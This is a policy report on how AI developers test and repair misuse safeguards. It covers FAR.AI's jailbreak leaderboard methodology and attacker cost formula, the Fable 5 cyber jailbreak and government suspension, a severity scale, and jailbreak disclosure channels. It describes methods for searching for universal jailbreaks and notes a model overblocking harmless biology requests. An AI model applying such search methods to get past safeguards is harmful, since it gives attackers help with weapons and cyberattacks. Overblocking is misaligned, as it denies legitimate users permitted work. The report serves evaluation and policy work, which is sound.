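Sometimes the public gets a different system from the one that testers attacked. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The updates probably helped, but the claim that they did rested on OpenAI's own work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work on the new model. This confirms that the developer has fixed known weaknesses, but it can't show that the fixes introduced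 no new ones.

Safety cases are also vulnerable to bias, since the developer usually writes the case, chooses many of the testers and wants to release the model. Outside review helps, but AISI isn't told how companies train their leading models and has no regulatory power, so it can tell a developer that an argument is weak but can't stop the release. It also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders often can't see what it found. Developers could make their cases easier to judge by stating before testing begins which results would make them delay a release, such as an expert finding a universal jailbreak in less than a day. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that whatever the testers found was acceptable.

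## How far protection differs between companies

Each developer tests its safeguards with its own questions and cut-offs, so nobody can compare Anthropic's results directly with Google's. FAR.AI, which measures safeguards by what it costs to break them, ran the same attacks on four companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two.

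### The same attacks on four models

The team assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, however innocently someone words the question. Outside experts reviewed this half. The other half make their harmful aim obvious.

The attacks combined 67 known techniques, most adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. The techniques can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. A combination that passed had to work on half of another 24 requests before the team ran it on all 72. It counted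 as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

Language models graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to comply with the request, stay on its subject and contain at least half of the harmful details in a rubric.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average spend per random find |
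|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The red-teamer hadn't tailored the 500 combinations to any model, but 77% were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models differ much less without a jailbreak. The team also sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times. Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one request harmfully at least once, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15. Testing only plain requests would have made Google's safeguards look as strong as OpenAI's.

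The gap between companies did not appear in biology, where no combination was universal against any of the four models. All four companies' outer filters blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model began to write. Gemini and Grok blocked none of the cyber requests this way, while GPT-5.6 Sol blocked most of them and Fable 5 blocked every request in every domain. The range of subjects the outer filters cover explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few chemical or explosives requests at that stage and still withstood the attacks.

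A new version may close the gaps in some domains but not others. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

The automated graders were strict, which weakens the biology result. When people checked 600 graded answers, they found the graders had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% cut-off. The result for Grok 4.3 shows that the cut-off could be reached, but some working biology jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. This matters less for Anthropic and OpenAI, because people read 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's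 GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successful jailbreaks.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when it was still blocking almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. The test included no harmless requests, so Fable 5's perfect record on the leaderboard doesn't reflect this overblocking.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, the total the team spent attacking a model at random divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 found for Grok may be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find a first one. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, and runs a longer test of 103 requests only if at least half of the eight succeed:

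cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*

*c* is the average price of one query. *s* is the average chance that a combination passes the short test, so the square brackets give the expected number of queries per combination. *V* is the number of combinations in the pool and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *V*/*W* is how many the attacker has to work through before one succeeds. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful combinations share no techniques, and rises as they share more. 103 is the sample size needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates.

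Suppose a query costs five cents, a tenth of combinations pass the short test, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both, and *R* is 2. The attacker needs 17.5 queries per combination and has to test 50 combinations, which costs about $44. Doubling that to account for near-duplicates gives about $88.

By this method, a first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. The two measures can also rank a single model's domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but under the formula it is the most expensive of Grok's four breakable domains, most likely because many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates.

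If no combination succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI instead sets *W* to 3, using the same rule that gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the success rate after *n* failures. In a pool of 1,000 combinations, the attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI uses this method to get its lower bound of about $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

That bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, someone who tried 100 of them would have a 26% chance of finding one for less than a third of the average cost. The bound also can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is $14,200 for both. It is the same for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula includes each model's price per query. FAR.AI seems to have applied a single ceiling to every case in which it found nothing.

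FAR.AI gets its gap of more than a hundredfold by comparing the $58 average with the $14,200 bound, which are different measures. If the formula is used for both, the bound is still about 140 times the cost of Grok's cheapest domain, but only about 46 times the cost of Gemini's. For an attacker who skips the short test, Grok's cheapest domain costs $719 and the ratio falls to about 20. The true gaps could be larger, since nobody knows how much it would cost to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The order of the models is more reliable than the ratios because it stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

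These figures cover only query fees for someone who already has FAR.AI's software, so they don't show what a criminal would actually pay. They leave out the work of building the software and the risk of a ban. An attacker searching this way would send hundreds or thousands of openly dangerous requests, which are what monitoring is best at noticing. But someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum pays nothing for the search.

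### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably produce practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose attacks that several companies' released models already withstand with defences those companies have described publicly, so a developer that fails the standard can't blame the limits of current science. Governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, or use it to decide which models and domains need closer testing.

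Passing FAR.AI's test shows much less than failing it. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations but not AISI's experts, who could adapt their attacks. FAR.AI left out every attack that is adjusted based on the model's responses, because running such a search for each request would have cost too much. It acknowledges that these attacks can work especially well on the best-defended models. It also tested only chat, so the results don't cover a model that carries out a long hacking task with tools, and it didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

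The results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested the newest of the models in one week in July, then shared its unredacted findings with the companies so they could fix the problems. A company could block the specific combinations that worked without fixing the underlying weakness, so passing a later test will be convincing only if FAR.AI uses new attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. The standard would also benefit from a limit on false positives.

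### Newer models, other rankings

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record run by a company that tests AI security, covers more recent models. For 54 models, it gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

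Google's model is again easier to break than OpenAI's, but by a factor of two to four. Gray Swan also ran a public competition in November, in which 4,508 people attacked anonymous models. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

These gaps are smaller than FAR.AI's partly because the two organisations measure different things. Gray Swan averages over attempts, so even attacks that rarely work add to a model's score. FAR.AI counts only jailbreaks that work on at least a set share of requests. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests against one model and 80% against another counts as universal only against the second, so a modest difference in reliability can leave one model with no universal jailbreaks and another with dozens. A model could also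 do badly on Gray Swan's measure and well on FAR.AI's if many different attacks each worked on a few requests but none worked on most of them.

Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed, but by less than the success rate per attempt would suggest, because the attempts aren't independent. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, tested 15 open-weight models on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. The most permissive, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have complied at least once in five tries with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was 68.3%, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time.

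The ranking can change again when models are also scored on how they handle harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that combines five sets of tests. A model's score depends on how many harmful requests it refuses and how many harmless ones on similar subjects it answers, with refusals counting for more. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests but answered only 70% of harmless ones would score 89, while one that refused 95% and answered 98% would score 96. Fable 5's heavy blocking in July would have lowered its score on this index, though it didn't on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

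The index is useful to a business choosing a model, but it is a less direct measure of protection against weapons misuse. It covers self-harm and child safety as well as weapons and hacking, so a high overall score could hide a weakness in one category. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without separate classifiers, as an attacker would, but tests closed models through their developers' own services. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped write the list of risks that the index is based on.

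Conventional terrorism gets less attention. FAR.AI tests requests about explosives, but the American government's testing agreements with AI companies cover only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The report found no apparent plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to someone who wants help with a terrorist attack. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional threats about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction.

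### Does the weakest model decide how safe everyone is?

FAR.AI argues that attackers refused by one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model attackers can access. This conclusion depends almost entirely on how often attackers switch models, and FAR.AI offers no data on that.

Imagine 1,000 would-be attackers spread evenly over four equally capable models. Strong safeguards stop everyone, weak ones stop nobody, and anyone who keeps looking eventually finds a weak model if there is one. The number who get help is then:

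| Share of refused attackers who try elsewhere | Two weak models | One weak model | No weak models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| Half | 750 | 625 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If no attackers switch companies, each company that repairs its safeguards protects the public from its own share of attackers. If all of them switch, the first repair gives no protection, because the attackers move to the company that hasn't made its repair, and the second repair then stops them all. Even if only half switch, the second repair stops five times as many attackers as the first.

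There is little evidence about what attackers actually do. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes how Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, uses AI in combat and daily operations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. That could mean trying one chatbot after another, or using whatever is already on their phones and giving up when it refuses.

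*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, so a weakly protected model is only one possible cause. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. An investigation after such an attack could reveal which models the attackers had tried and which had refused them. But this single case would be misleading, because it would leave out people who gave up after their first refusal. Records of refused users who later turn up at another company would be better evidence, but no single company has them.

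Some attackers are probably more likely than others to switch to another company's model. An angry person acting on impulse may stop at a refusal, but an organised group that has spent months on a plan can easily open accounts with four companies. The organised group is also more likely to cause mass casualties, so FAR.AI's claim is probably most accurate for the attackers who matter most. Each extra company they try is another chance for them to be noticed, but a ban from one doesn't keep them out of the next.

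A poorly guarded model is dangerous only if it is capable enough to help. A determined attacker will look for the most capable model they can break, and they can always fall back on an open-weight model. Strong safeguards on the best model therefore still deny attackers the extra help it could give beyond the best model they can break. On a general index of ability from Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October, Gemini 4 Argon 50 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. The index doesn't measure how much worse the lower two would be at helping with a weapon, and the difference may be large for some tasks and negligible for others.

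If attackers switch to less protected models, strengthening safeguards further at Anthropic or OpenAI is worth less than bringing the other companies up to the Minimal Standard, and governments have a good reason to require that standard of every company. If most attackers don't switch, the safeguards on the most widely used products matter most, and a leaderboard that lists every model equally is a poor guide to where the risk is.

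## What happens when a safeguard is broken

In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic switched the model off for every user. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to settle the question. FAR.AI tested the model in July, only about two weeks after it came back online.

### From a report to a repair

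A developer first has to find out that a safeguard has failed. It may learn this from a bounty hunter, a customer, another company or its own monitoring. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a standard OpenAI plan in which a response team works out the cause and extent of an incident, contains it and reports it to outside bodies.

Next, staff try to reproduce the jailbreak. Many software bugs can be reproduced every time, but a model's answers vary, so a prompt that worked for the person who reported it may work only three times in ten for the developer. Someone also has to check whether the model's answer is correct, which can require a virologist or an expert in exploits.

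The developer then judges how severe the problem is and decides how quickly to act. Software companies have had a shared scale for rating severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for about two decades. Until mid-2026, AI developers had no similar shared scale.

Repairing a safeguard is also less certain than repairing ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code without changing the rest of the program, but retraining a classifier to stop a jailbreak usually blocks some harmless requests too, and the developer can only estimate how often the jailbreak still works. Hosted models have the advantage that a fix reaches every user at once, while ordinary software stays vulnerable until its owners install the patch.

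Finally, the developer tells those affected, who may include competitors, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. For software, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has taken reports since 1988, coordinated repairs between companies and published advisories afterwards. AI companies have no equivalent that they all use.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about another subject with White House officials, who suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that other companies' models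 were also a concern. At least five more companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

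The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with its new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false positives.

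Anthropic shut the models down less than five hours after the letter, but more than two weeks passed before it could offer a repaired version. Switching a model off is the fastest way to stop a jailbreak, but it also takes the model away from everyone using it harmlessly. Anthropic might instead have sent all code-repair requests to a weaker model while it trained the classifier. Programmers would have lost a lot, but most other users could have kept using the models. It isn't clear that the government would have accepted this.

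### How much the bypass gave away

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

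Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She writes in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The requests that succeeded were ones defenders make every day, and turning the output into working test scripts took several manual steps.

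More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders value these models but weak evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had at least spoken with technical staff involved. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Stamos also thought the findings weren't unique to Anthropic's models.

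Administration officials thought the problem was much worse. They believed the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They have offered no public evidence.

Anthropic has the better evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but it is less clear what else the technique could have found. Known and planted flaws are convenient tests because researchers already have the answers, but weaker models can often find them too. Researchers would have to try the bypass on flaws that other models miss to learn whether it released abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

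### The government's account

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible, while Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. Both of these claims could be true, since Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

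Lutnick's letter relied on laws against technology reaching an adversary's military intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before Congress, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other departments had reviewed the order, and that Kessler said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body.

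Anthropic says, however, that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, weak safeguards are a poor explanation for an emergency order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had widened foreign access to Mythos. The jailbreak may therefore have given officials a reason to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

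Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for software that people use over the internet. A Harvard Law Review essay calls it an unsettled question whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government.

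A government can't simply accept a developer's own judgement that a jailbreak is minor, so some power to halt a release is reasonable. Anthropic supports such a power, provided it comes with a transparent process set out in law. But if Anthropic's source is right, the company had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that nobody had described. That would have been too little time to reproduce the jailbreak, let alone fix it.

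Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the behaviour 99% of the time, but its extra false positives do weaken the model for defenders, as Moussouris warned. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris adds that most of the organisations affected will never qualify for Mythos. By contrast, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a statement from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, concludes that the repaired model gives attackers no significant new abilities. It also notes that Amazon's testers helped improve the safeguards.

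### A scale for severity

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners, Amazon among them. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

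- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

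The sum of the four scores determines the level, except that a capability gain of 0 makes the jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because no quick repair exists, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

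Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw revealed in December 2021 in a very widely used Java logging library. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The jailbreak would have scored 0 for breadth if it had found nothing else, but an assessor could still have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

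Now suppose the same jailbreak produces the same answer today. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and takes one prompt to use. The ban on lowering a score presumably applies only within one assessment, and this is a new one against better tools.

Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything in it. Anthropic proposed this rule just after a dispute in which its main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. Other companies and governments should therefore examine the rule closely, although Amazon's part in the work is some reassurance.

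The rule also makes a jailbreak's score depend on other companies' models. As those models improve, a jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less severe even if Anthropic fixes nothing. This makes sense for measuring what an attacker gains, but it can hide how many companies need to fix a weakness. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival system that rates a technique higher the more models and companies it affects. A jailbreak that gets modest help from ten models could rank high on that system and low on Anthropic's.

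Anthropic plans to use the CJS scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has set no deadline for finishing a repair. The scale covers only cybersecurity, and a biological version would be harder to apply because uplift in biology is so uncertain.

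### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Amazon could reach Anthropic's staff directly, but most researchers can't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outsiders often have no safe way to report what they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and received a range of responses, including no reply.

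| Route | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons bounties | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Researchers need consent to discuss findings |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone, with no such agreement | No payment, and only cyber jailbreaks |
| Google's feedback buttons | Any user | No acknowledgement, and no way to describe the method |
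| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No assurance of a reply |
| Public posts | Anyone | Attackers can read them before a repair |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to address them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

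Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but the ban continues after it is fixed. The agreements also do not make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's cyber programme, which it opened after the suspension, explicitly allows such warnings and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber than about weapons.

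Companies have other reasons to keep quiet. A confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing, and written records of a known danger could help someone sue them later. Companies also grade reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria. Researchers take risks too, because testing a model for harmful answers can breach its terms of use.

Some researchers publish their findings instead. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X as evidence of a Fable 5 jailbreak, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots didn't show a bypass of its core safeguards. Readers had no independent grader to check either claim. Publication can force a company to respond, but if a weapons jailbreak works, publishing it also makes it available to everyone else.

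### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now: let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, publish the grading criteria, accept reports all year, and share jailbreak data with each other. Researchers could also appeal a grade to an independent expert. The Frontier Model Forum's members already have a sharing agreement, though nobody outside knows how much they use it.

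None of this needs new science, and Anthropic's cyber programme already does part of it. A company could object that publishing even a general description helps attackers, particularly if other models remain vulnerable. That is a good reason to delay publication until the other companies have fixed their models, but not to withhold the description permanently.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, as a longer-term measure, an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would vet researchers, grade their reports, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies together, and pay bounties from a fund that the companies contribute to. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models, which outsiders currently can't compare. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about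 AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, but companies don't have to take part.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks, so it would need excellent security. Notifying governments immediately could also lead to more suspensions like Fable 5's if officials receive a frightening report before anyone has tested it. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by sending a provisional severity grade with each report, so that officials don't have to choose between the developer's assessment and another company's warning.

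## What safeguards cost and how that competes with building stronger models

Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model. Most safeguard costs are less visible. A developer pays for extra computation on every request, loses some legitimate use, employs staff, releases models later and funds research into better methods.

### Five kinds of cost

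Safeguards now need little extra computing power. Anthropic's first practical classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power a model needed, and its newest add roughly 1%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If half of that went to answering customers' requests, which is only a guess, the older classifiers would have cost about $2 billion for the quarter and the newer ones about $84 million. The percentage should fall further as the protected models grow.

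Safeguards now block less legitimate use in some areas and more in others. Retraining cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%, while the June repair caused more false alarms for programmers. The loss tends to grow as a model improves, because more of its answers would help an attacker, so the developer has more to block, and each blocked answer would have been more useful to an honest user.

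Safeguards can also drive customers away entirely. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, lists Fable's data retention rules among the likely reasons, along with unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each contributed.

Staff costs also rise as models become more capable, because each new dangerous ability needs its own experts, written rules and testers. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by transferring people from other teams, but it didn't give a headcount. The transfers also slowed or stopped the work those people had been doing.

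Delay is probably the most expensive of the five. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter is about $1.3 billion a week. If launching a model six weeks late lowered that revenue by 5% during those weeks, the company would lose about $390 million, enough to employ 390 engineers for a year at $1 million each. The 5% is invented, but a delay of any given length costs more as revenue grows, and more capable models may need longer delays.

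Of the five costs, only research can reduce the others. Work on probes let developers run live checks with little compute, and a better-written constitution let more biology students use Fable 5. But developers have to keep doing this research because attackers adapt and models improve.

### What the companies disclose

There is no reliable public figure for how much money or how many people any frontier developer devotes to preventing misuse. The nearest figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). AI-led research and development used about 12%.

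The 6% covers all safety work, including research on models that act wrongly on their own, so the share for misuse is presumably smaller. The figure covers a little over a week and excludes the computing power used to serve customers, which is where live classifiers run.

Computing power is a poor measure of safeguard work. Biologists who write rules for classifiers and investigators who read flagged conversations use almost none. A company that uses 6% of its research computing for safety could easily have 3% or 20% of its staff working on it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026), and the computing figure neither confirms nor refutes that.

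The staffing figures have similar problems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. But alignment is mainly about how the model behaves, and much of the security work protects the model's weights from theft, so only some of these people will work on misuse.

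Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate their computing power, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators working within the company monitor such figures. These figures would be much more informative about safeguards if companies counted misuse prevention separately from other safety work and all used the same method.

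Money probably isn't the main limit on Anthropic's safeguards. Mowshowitz reports that before its share sale the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. A hypothetical budget of $1 billion a year for preventing misuse would be less than 1% of that cash. Skilled people and time before a launch are much scarcer, and the teams building stronger models want both.

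### Why a developer stops too early

A developer that cares only about its own finances will spend on safeguards until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. If other people bear most of the harm, it will spend too little.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse of a model without safeguards would cause an expected $1 billion of harm a year, and that each $10 million spent on safeguards halves the remaining harm. Suppose also that the developer bears a tenth of the harm.

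| Total spending | Harm prevented by the last $10 million | Developer's share of that saving | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $500 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| $20 million | $250 million | $25 million | $250 million |
| $30 million | $125 million | $12.5 million | $125 million |
| $40 million | $62.5 million | $6.3 million | $62.5 million |
| $50 million | $31.3 million | $3.1 million | $31.3 million |
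| $60 million | $15.6 million | $1.6 million | $15.6 million |
| $70 million | $7.8 million | $0.8 million | $7.8 million |

Spending $60 million on safeguards is best for society, because the sixth $10 million prevents $15.6 million of harm, while the seventh would prevent only $7.8 million. The developer stops at $30 million because the next $10 million would save it only $6.3 million. It therefore spends $30 million less than is best for society, and the expected harm is $109 million higher.

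More generally, if *s* is the developer's share of the harm and *b* is the harm that the next dollar would prevent, the developer stops when:

*s* × *b* = 1

It would be best for society if the developer kept adding safeguards until *b* = 1. When *s* is 0.1, the developer stops at *b* = 10, so it skips every measure that would prevent between $1 and $10 of harm per dollar spent.

In a catastrophe, a developer might plausibly bear a tenth of the damage. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, even if it helped cause a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage. Its share could be smaller, since investigators might never learn which AI model the attacker used. For a small but embarrassing attack, the share could be above 1, because the damage to the company's reputation might exceed the victims' losses. Under this economic model, developers would therefore neglect the worst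 attacks most.

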